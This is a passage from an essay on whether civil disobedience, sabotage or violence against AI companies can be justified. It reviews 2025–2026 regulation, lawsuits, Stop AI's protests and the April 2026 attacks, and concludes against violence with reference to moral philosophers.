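When Kaufmyn sat down outside OpenAI, the case for such a protest was fairly strong. A month earlier, Donald Trump had revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. In September 2024, California's governor had vetoed a bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the largest models, after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, and few voters had been asked about any of this.

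The political process has become more open since then, though unevenly. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. California's Senate Bill 53 became law two months later, requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law. None of these measures lets a public body refuse permission for a dangerous model, which is what opponents who complain about consent want.

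Industry has fought stricter rules. In August 2025, investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. Its backers included OpenAI's Greg Brockman. In December, Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws. Lobbying is legal, and protesters may lobby too, but Markovits's argument is stronger if one side can keep a question from coming to a vote.

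In September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord with the White House that covers internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* describes Trump as encouraging the companies to police themselves, though open to more guardrails. Because only the companies enforce the accord, it does little for people who distrust them.

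The companies say they want rules. After Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, a company spokesperson said that governments have "an important role to play in setting robust safety standards" and that policies should cover the whole industry. He added that the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Opponents can test such statements by asking which bill the company supports and whether its executives are paying to defeat that bill's sponsors.

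Florida's court request was still pending in November 2026. In October, eight other states had sued OpenAI, asking for an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that the models share human values. On 12 November, four nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court to halt new models at five companies. They announced the suit, which relies on California's law against unfair business practices, in Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). Days later, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the July break-in, according to Sostav, a Russian trade site relaying a report by MediaPost.

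These suits may all fail. A judge might say that stopping an industry is a job for Congress, and Congress might leave it to the courts and the president. If every branch of government leaves the decision to another, people are entitled to call the process blocked, even though every official channel appears open. One lost case would not be enough to show this. Democrats also regained control of Congress in November 2026, and many of them want regulation, so opponents have a new legislature to persuade.

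For Americans, then, lawful channels are slow but not closed. Slowness can still be a serious complaint. If the chance of catastrophe were 1% a year and a binding law took three years, people would face a risk of 1 − 0.99<sup>3</sup>, or about 3%, while they waited. That risk supports disobedience only to the extent that disobedience would reduce it, and a sit-in that doesn't bring the law forward wouldn't.

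The democratic argument is strongest for people outside the United States, who have no vote there, but they are also the least able to protest at OpenAI's offices. American protesters sometimes claim to act on their behalf, and that claim would be more convincing if the protesters had consulted them.

Protesters should choose a target that fits their complaint. In August 2026, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before police removed them (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). If the complaint is that lobbyists are keeping a question from the public, a lobbying office is a better target than a research building. A long occupation would be harder to defend, because the company's staff have as much right to petition Congress as the students do.

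Kaufmyn seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. Stop AI has begun to demonstrate outside San Francisco's City Hall because, she told Gazetteer SF, legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". In October 2026, protesters at the rally covered in KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) called on Congress to regulate AI. The more attention legislators give such demands, the harder it is to claim that only a blockade can raise the question.

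Stop AI had hoped that the trial would serve as a democratic forum, with "a jury of normal people" considering the threat of extinction. Jurors can decide whether a defendant broke the law, but they can't call their own witnesses, write a safety standard, or speak for those who disagree. An acquittal would have been good publicity, but it would not have shown that the public consented to a ban.

### Conscience and the duty to resist

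Some philosophers think Rawls and Dworkin ask too much of protesters. Kimberley Brownlee's *Conscience and Conviction* (2012) bases a moral right to civil disobedience on respect for sincere conviction. A person shows such conviction by living consistently with it, judging others by the same standard, accepting the risks of acting on it, and trying to explain it to others. Brownlee thinks someone who breaks the law openly to communicate her beliefs often meets this test better than someone who quietly asks for a personal exemption.

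She argues that the law burdens people too heavily if it always makes them choose between obedience and their deepest commitments. It should therefore allow some of them a defence based on conviction, which would excuse their actions without declaring them right. She treats necessity as a separate defence, which justifies disobedience that protects people's basic needs.

The distinction applies to Kaufmyn. She had a long record of activism, including short spells in jail over nuclear disarmament and other causes, and she explained her reasons to anyone who would listen. On Brownlee's view, this would be a good reason for a court to treat her leniently, even if the court thought she was wrong about AI, but it wouldn't show that she was justified.

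Even if people have a right to disobey the law, using it can be unwise or harmful. People have a right to say false things about vaccines, for example, but it is still wrong to say them. A right based on conviction can protect a protester from harsh punishment, but it can't oblige a driver blocked by the protest to miss his hospital appointment.

Candice Delmas, who defended prisoners' right to hunger strike, goes further in *A Duty to Resist* (2018). Philosophers usually say that we should obey the law because we owe our fellow citizens fairness, justice or help when they are in danger. Delmas argues that these same duties can require us to resist serious injustice, sometimes by breaking the law. She does not insist that the resistance be civil, and thinks that covert acts, such as leaking secrets or sheltering migrants, and acts that offend people can also be justified.

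Her argument from the duty to help people in danger is the most relevant to AI. If a passer-by sees a child drowning and can save him with little risk or effort, she must, even if it means crossing a lawn marked "no trespassing". An employee who learns that her company is about to release a system that failed a safety test is in a similar position if she can warn a regulator by sending one file. A confidentiality agreement would be a weak reason for silence, and she may leak the file anonymously, since the public needs the evidence more than it needs to know who leaked it.

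The duty is much less clear for a member of the public outside OpenAI's doors. A protester doesn't know whether her blockade will help anyone, whereas the passer-by can see the child and knows that pulling him out will save him. A month in jail is also a considerable hardship. Even someone who shares Kaufmyn's estimate of the danger can reasonably decide to write to her representative instead. Delmas gives good reasons to think that people who fear a catastrophe must do something, but they can usually meet that duty lawfully.

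### What if everyone claimed the same licence?

In January 2021, protesters at Dodger Stadium in Los Angeles disrupted one of the largest vaccination sites in the United States, and officials closed the entrance for about an hour. Some of the protesters believed that the vaccines were killing people. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, members of Operation Rescue sat down in front of abortion clinics across America, and thousands went to jail. They believed that they were saving babies, and could argue that the danger was immediate and that a closed clinic performed no abortions that day.

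The clinic blockades, then, had a stronger case than Kaufmyn's on two elements of the necessity defence. Californian courts rejected the defence anyway, because the blockaders were interfering with other people's constitutional rights. More recently, Zoe Rosenberg took four chickens from a Californian poultry plant and argued that she was rescuing them from cruelty. A jury convicted her of felony conspiracy and other charges, and she received 90 days in jail (Fortune, 2025).

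An opponent of AI might reply that she is right and these people are wrong. She may be, but they would say the same about her, and if the rule is "break the law if you are right", everyone who is confident will follow it. Dworkin built his theory around kinds of conviction to avoid this problem. But in principle his theory gives a person who believes that abortion kills a child the same permission as the civil rights marcher, since both have a complaint about justice.

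Evidence can distinguish some of these cases. Researchers had tested the vaccines in large trials before the stadium protest, and a reasonable person who checked the evidence would have learned that they saved far more people than they harmed. Frontier AI has no comparable record, so a protester who fears it isn't ignoring an established scientific answer, though that doesn't make every protest against it reasonable.

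Evidence can't settle the dispute about abortion in the same way, because the two sides disagree about the moral status of a foetus. Rules about conduct are more useful, since each side can accept them without giving up its view. Protesters should act in the open, leave exits clear and let through anyone who needs care. They may delay only the people who make the decision they oppose, and only for as long as it takes to be heard. These rules would allow a short sit-in at the office of a vaccine company, an abortion lobby or an AI developer, but not closing the stadium gate, because the people in the queue had come for a vaccine.

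An AI protester can test her plans by imagining vaccine opponents using the same tactics. If she would be angry to see them delay a patient for an hour, she can't justify delaying one herself on the grounds that the catastrophe she fears is bigger. Nobody was queuing at OpenAI on the Saturday Kaufmyn protested there, but she could have moved to the sidewalk a few feet away after being photographed, and her argument would have reached the public just as well.

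## Does belief in a coming catastrophe justify sabotage or violence?

Wynd Kaufmyn feared that AI could wipe out humanity within three years, and she protested by sitting outside an office that was closed for the weekend. A critic may wonder why someone with that fear would stop there. Most people think a passer-by may shoot a gunman who is about to fire into a crowd, and many admire the German officers who tried to kill Hitler in 1944. If AI companies are going to kill eight billion people, force against them looks easier to justify than force against the gunman. Someone who predicts extinction but condemns violence therefore seems either not to believe the prediction or to lack the courage to act on it.

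Sceptics use this consistency challenge to argue that the fear of extinction is insincere, while a few frightened people treat it as permission for violence. Opponents of abortion have faced a version of it for decades, since many of them say that abortion is murder. In 1994, Paul Hill accepted the argument and shot dead a doctor and his volunteer escort outside a clinic in Florida. Major anti-abortion groups condemned him. Few opponents of AI believe that violence is always wrong, so most of them need a better answer to the challenge than that.

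### The attacks of April 2026

On 6 April 2026, someone fired into the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. The shots injured nobody, but Wu reports in *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician* that bullets landed a few steps from the table where Gibson's eight-year-old son plays. Police gave no details of a suspect at the time.

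Prosecutors say that four days later Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. He faces state charges including attempted murder and attempted arson, and federal charges involving explosives and an unregistered firearm. ABC News' *Man charged with attempted murder after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (2026) reports that a second attempted murder count concerns a security guard. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, and his lawyer blamed a mental health crisis "and not any desire to harm", according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026).

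The court heard on 8 July that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, though the defence was not seeking this. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, and that the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. No court had yet tried the charges.

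Moreno-Gama had posted on Pause AI's online forum, which anyone can join. The group disavowed the attack and said he had never been a formal member. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, called it "the opposite of everything we stand for" in an interview quoted in Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*. Stop AI said Moreno-Gama had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. It also said it had removed co-founders the year before over "provocative statements regarding violence". In Indianapolis, the neighbourhood group fighting the data centre condemned the shooting and said it would not let violence define its movement, according to Mirror Indy (2026).

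### When force in defence of others is justified

Philosophers who write about self-defence require that harming someone be proportionate, be a last resort and have a prospect of success. They usually add that the threat must be imminent and that the person harmed must be liable, meaning that he has done something that removes his normal protection against being harmed. Shooting a gunman who is about to fire into a crowd meets every condition. He has chosen to threaten innocent people, he is about to fire, shooting him will stop him, nothing less harmful would work in time, and one death is proportionate to saving a crowd.

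An AI case could meet them too. Suppose an engineer is about to release a system that he and a colleague both know will kill millions of people, and he ignores her pleas to stop. She would be justified in dragging him away from the keyboard. A pessimist about AI should admit this, which answers part of the consistency challenge by showing that the pessimist applies ordinary morality to AI. But the attacks that people have in mind look very different from this case.

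The pessimist's best candidate for liability to defensive force is an executive who knows that the technology may kill everyone and builds it anyway. Most staff are harder to classify, because many of them sincerely think they are making AI safer. The philosopher Jeff McMahan discusses a careful driver whose well-maintained car suddenly veers towards a pedestrian. McMahan holds that the driver is liable because he chose to drive, knowing that cars occasionally do this. Other philosophers think this is too harsh on someone who did nothing wrong. But even McMahan thinks people are liable only to harm that helps to avert the threat, so the pedestrian has no right to kill the driver if killing him wouldn't save her.

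Liability also needs a limit. An AI company depends on engineers, chipmakers, shareholders, electricians and millions of subscribers. If any contribution to the danger made people liable, a pessimist could justify attacking almost anyone, including a friend who pays for a chatbot. Gibson had only supported a building in his district, and his son had done nothing. The guard in San Francisco had not endangered anyone either.

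The threat is also not imminent in the way the gunman's is. Before AI can cause extinction, people must train more capable systems, decide to run them and fail to contain them, and at each stage somebody could decide otherwise. Reichstadter's worry that the last chance to act may pass unnoticed is a reason to act early, but not violently. Imminence matters because it shows that the time for milder measures has run out, but in late 2026 courts, legislatures and the companies are still arguing about what to do.

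### What an attack would achieve

Shooting the gunman ends the danger because he is the only one firing. Many companies in several countries build frontier AI, and they publish research, hire one another's staff and keep copies of their models. If the leading company would build a superintelligence in 24 months and its closest rival in 26, an attack that set the leader back six months would delay superintelligence by only two. The rival would then finish first, and the pessimist thinks its system would kill everyone too.

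She might answer that two more months of life for everyone would still be worth a great deal. If there is a 90% chance of extinction, the delay adds an expected 0.9 × 8.2 billion × 1/6 of a year, or about 1.2 billion years of life. An attack that killed a few people could not directly take away as many. But her own estimates give her a strong reason not to attack, because most pessimists think only a binding international agreement can save humanity.

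Suppose she believes such a treaty would reduce the risk of extinction from 90% to 10%. Each percentage point by which an attack lowers the chance of a treaty then adds 0.01 × 0.8 × 8.2 billion, or about 66 million, expected deaths. At 40 years of life lost per death, that comes to 2.6 billion years, more than twice what the delay gained. The attack would do more harm than good if it made a treaty even half a percentage point less likely. Raising her estimate of the danger doesn't help justify the attack, since it also makes losing the treaty worse.

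Nobody can measure a change of half a point, but the available evidence suggests that violence sets back the cause it is meant to serve. Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) reports that Gibson continued to support the data centre after the attack. Neither attack is known to have delayed a model. The attacks have also had consequences for peaceful opponents. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) cites reports that American law enforcement has begun monitoring local opposition to data centres as a possible threat to national security.

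The sociologist Doug McAdam is more optimistic about radicals' effect on a movement. He told Duffy that violent outbursts can give moderates more credibility, and that the movement against AI was gaining visibility and leverage even as people criticised its fringe. Experiments on radical flanks partly support him, but they tested reactions to disruption and property damage, not attempted murder. Attention is also of limited use if the movement's members have to use it to explain that they don't want to kill anyone.

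Violence would especially damage the cooperation that a pause depends on. Opponents need engineers to reveal failed tests, companies to admit inspectors, and rival governments to believe that a treaty's supporters will keep their word. An engineer who fears for her family is less likely to meet a campaigner, and a company under threat has a defensible reason to hide where its computers are and who runs them. OpenAI was already encouraging staff to remove their badges before leaving the office. The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech’s figureheads* quotes a security executive who had seen a clear rise in technology companies' demand for protection.

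### Can the stakes override everything else?

Many philosophers think that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best result. A surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor and use his organs to save five patients. Similarly, a campaigner may not endanger a guard or a child to frighten an executive, even if it would work, because the guard and the child have a right not to be used in this way.

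Some philosophers allow exceptions when the stakes are high enough, and extinction seems to qualify if anything does. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer argued that a "supreme emergency" may permit a country to attack innocent people. He thought Britain faced one early in the Second World War, when a Nazi victory seemed close and bombing German cities was its only means of attack. He condemned the bombing that continued after Britain had powerful allies and other ways to fight.

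Walzer's exception applies only when a danger is both close and appalling and there is no other means of defence. Walzer also reserved it for political communities, and held that individuals may not kill innocent people even to save their own lives. The pessimist can reject the restriction to political communities because extinction would destroy every community, but she would still have to show that the attack could avert the danger.

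John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people need governments partly because they are biased judges in their own cases. Someone who decides alone whom to harm also hears no defence, faces no appeal and can't undo a mistake. Certainty doesn't remove these problems. Paul Hill, who killed an abortion doctor in 1994, was as certain as any pessimist about AI, and a dying patient who wanted to attack campaigners for delaying her cure might be just as certain.

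The unilateralist's curse makes this worse, because among thousands of people who fear AI, those who act will tend to be the most confident. Some may also be mentally ill. If Moreno-Gama was psychotic, as his lawyer says, he was in no condition to judge whether an exception to the rule against violence applied to him. A rule that allows private killing in extreme circumstances has to be judged by how everyone who thinks they are in those circumstances will act on it.

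### "Violence will not help"

After the attack on Altman's home, Stop AI's Valerie Sizemore told AFP that "violence will not help". She is very probably right. But someone with no other objection to violence would have to drop this one whenever she was persuaded that a particular plan would help.

People planning violence usually think their plan is the exception. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995 in a failed campaign against industrial society. He is still the "ideological forefather" of violent opposition to technology, according to *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), an article from GNET, a research network on extremism. His admirers could conclude from his failure that violence doesn't work, or that he chose the wrong victims. An argument against violence based only on its results doesn't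 rule out the second conclusion.

Rejecting violence only because it wouldn't work also gives potential victims little reassurance. An engineer would hardly feel safe with a neighbour whose only reason for not hurting her was that it wouldn't slow her employer down. She wants to know that he would leave her alone even if hurting her would slow the company down.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, took a firmer position that still starts from consequences. In a 2008 essay, he argued that people evolved to find good reasons for acts that serve their own interests, such as seizing power "for the good of the tribe". They should therefore distrust the conclusion that a terrible act would be for the best, and keep to the rule against it even when they can't see the flaw in their reasoning. On this view, planners who feel certain that such an act would work should take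 their certainty as a sign that their judgement has gone wrong.

Stop AI also described its leaders as "deeply committed to non-violence", so it has not relied on results alone. A movement does best to argue both that violence will fail and that it violates the victims' rights. The first argument may persuade someone who has stopped caring about those rights, and the second still applies to someone who believes his plan will succeed.

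### Is damage to property different?

Most of these objections concern harm to people, and a campaigner might accept them all and still want to wreck machines. Andreas Malm, a Swedish scholar of climate politics, defends such sabotage in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021). He argues that decades of peaceful protest have not stopped companies from building equipment that will burn fossil fuels for many years. He also thinks activists have misread history, because movements they regard as peaceful, such as the campaign for women's votes in Britain, had wings that destroyed property. In his view, governments should ban new fossil-fuel equipment, and if they refuse, activists may damage it, provided they don't hurt people.

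Malm is right that a machine has no rights. If smashing an empty server were the only way to save a life, anyone would be justified in smashing it and paying the owner afterwards. But saboteurs often can't limit the damage to property. In 1970, opponents of the Vietnam War bombed a building at the University of Wisconsin that housed an army research centre. Although they chose the middle of the night, they killed Robert Fassnacht, a physicist who was working late and had no connection with the army's research. Saboteurs who halted production at Tesla's factory near Berlin in 2024 also cut off electricity to nearby homes. Data centres have night staff too, and one that runs a chatbot may also run a hospital's systems.

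Sabotage can also escalate. If the first attack changes nothing, its organisers have to give up or do something worse, and those with the most scruples tend to leave. If the company hires armed guards, the next attempt is more likely to end in a death. Damaging property frightens the people who work there, who can't know that the saboteur intends to damage only machines.

The third objection is that saboteurs can't easily be held to account. People who practise civil disobedience act openly and explain themselves in court, whereas a saboteur has to hide if she wants to strike again. Unlike an anonymous leak, her act gives the public no evidence to examine, and a worker she injures by mistake may never learn whom to sue.

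Malm's case is also weaker for AI than for the climate. Each tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little to global warming, so keeping one power station closed does some good even if all the others keep running. A single developer would be enough to cause extinction through AI, so destroying one company's data centre achieves almost nothing if another company carries on.

Whether violence helps movements succeed is disputed. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the non-violent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Malm objects that some of the supposedly peaceful campaigns included riots and arson. He has a point, but it shows only that some movements that used violence won, not whether they won because of it or despite it. The campaigns in the study were also mostly trying to bring down governments or end occupations,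 so neither figure can be used to predict whether a campaign to stop an industry would succeed.

An emergency can justify damaging property, just as it justified the nurse in switching off the triage tool when she knew this would protect particular patients. But someone who sabotages a data centre to prevent extinction doesn't know whether the sabotage will prevent anything or who else depends on the machines.

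### Private force and a treaty

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with present methods would kill everyone, and call for an international treaty to stop it. Under the treaty, governments would monitor large collections of advanced chips and, as a last resort, use force against a country that built a forbidden data centre. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy such a data centre by air strike. Critics accuse him of advocating violence, and ask how he can object when a private person does the same thing on a smaller scale.

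He can object because almost every law ultimately depends on force. People who support income tax accept that officials may seize a tax evader's house, but they don't think neighbours may burn it down. Under a treaty, companies would know in advance what was forbidden and could avoid force by complying. Inspectors would have to produce evidence, and governments would be accountable for mistakes. The treaty would also bind every developer in the countries that signed, so stopping one would not just shift the work to another.

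This doesn't make every use of force by a state acceptable. An air strike could kill technicians who had no say in their government's decision, and a strike on a nuclear power could start a war. A country that never signed the treaty could say it had broken no promise, and the United Nations Charter generally allows countries to use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Governments would therefore have to meet the same conditions as anyone else, including liability, necessity and proportionality. They could do so more easily than a private attacker because they could try inspections, sanctions and negotiation first, and a credible threat might make the strike unnecessary.

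Even if the treaty is as hopeless as some people will say, private attacks would not enforce a ban that governments had refused to make. They would only make it harder for a government to adopt one without seeming to give in to terrorism.

### Who is responsible for radicalisation?

After the April attacks, several commentators blamed people who warn of extinction. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI panic, told AFP that such rhetoric had radicalised Moreno-Gama and "radicalizes the most vulnerable individuals". The Straits Times reports that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the rhetoric of those who want to pause or stop AI "out of control". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, called some criticism of AI "not necessarily responsible" and said such ideas have consequences.

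Others blame the industry. Abrams points out that technology leaders have spoken of disaster, and argues that people who see no response from government may feel they have to act themselves. In a survey she cites, only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Experts cited in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism*, by Combs (2026), think that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate.

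Neither side has much evidence about these particular attacks. According to court filings, Moreno-Gama wrote of "impending extinction", which fits Weiss-Blatt's account, but his lawyer's claim of psychosis would complicate any simple explanation. Talk of extinction is a poor explanation for the Indianapolis attack, since the note mentioned only data centres. GNET cites a study that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. That is concerning, but the fear may not cause the support, since people who distrust all powerful institutions might be more inclined to both. Very few people who tell a researcher that violence is acceptable ever commit any.

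The argument about responsibility also divided OpenAI's own staff. Jason Wolfe, who works there on making models behave as people intend, called the violence "terrible" and "unjustified", but objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers" and suggesting they should not express their concerns. Duffy reports that Wolfe softened his criticism of Lehane, the policy chief, after reading Lehane's full remarks.

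People shouldn't withhold a sincere warning just because somebody might misuse it. If an epidemiologist believes that a laboratory is about to release a deadly virus, she has to say so, even though a frightened listener might attack the staff. If she stays silent, nobody else can prevent the release, and other scientists can't correct her if she is wrong. The same applies to people who fear AI.

But the duty to warn doesn't cover everything a campaigner might say. Suppose she tells an audience that AI will kill their children, that a particular executive is a murderer, and that politics is hopeless. A listener who believes her is one step from concluding that he should attack the executive. She may make the first claim if she believes it and says how sure she is. The second turns a dispute about risk into an accusation of intent that she almost certainly can't support. The third is the most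 dangerous, because it removes the main reason to choose something milder than violence. An executive who says that nothing can stop AI also encourages people to think politics is hopeless. Both could instead tell their audiences which laws are still undecided and whom to contact about them.
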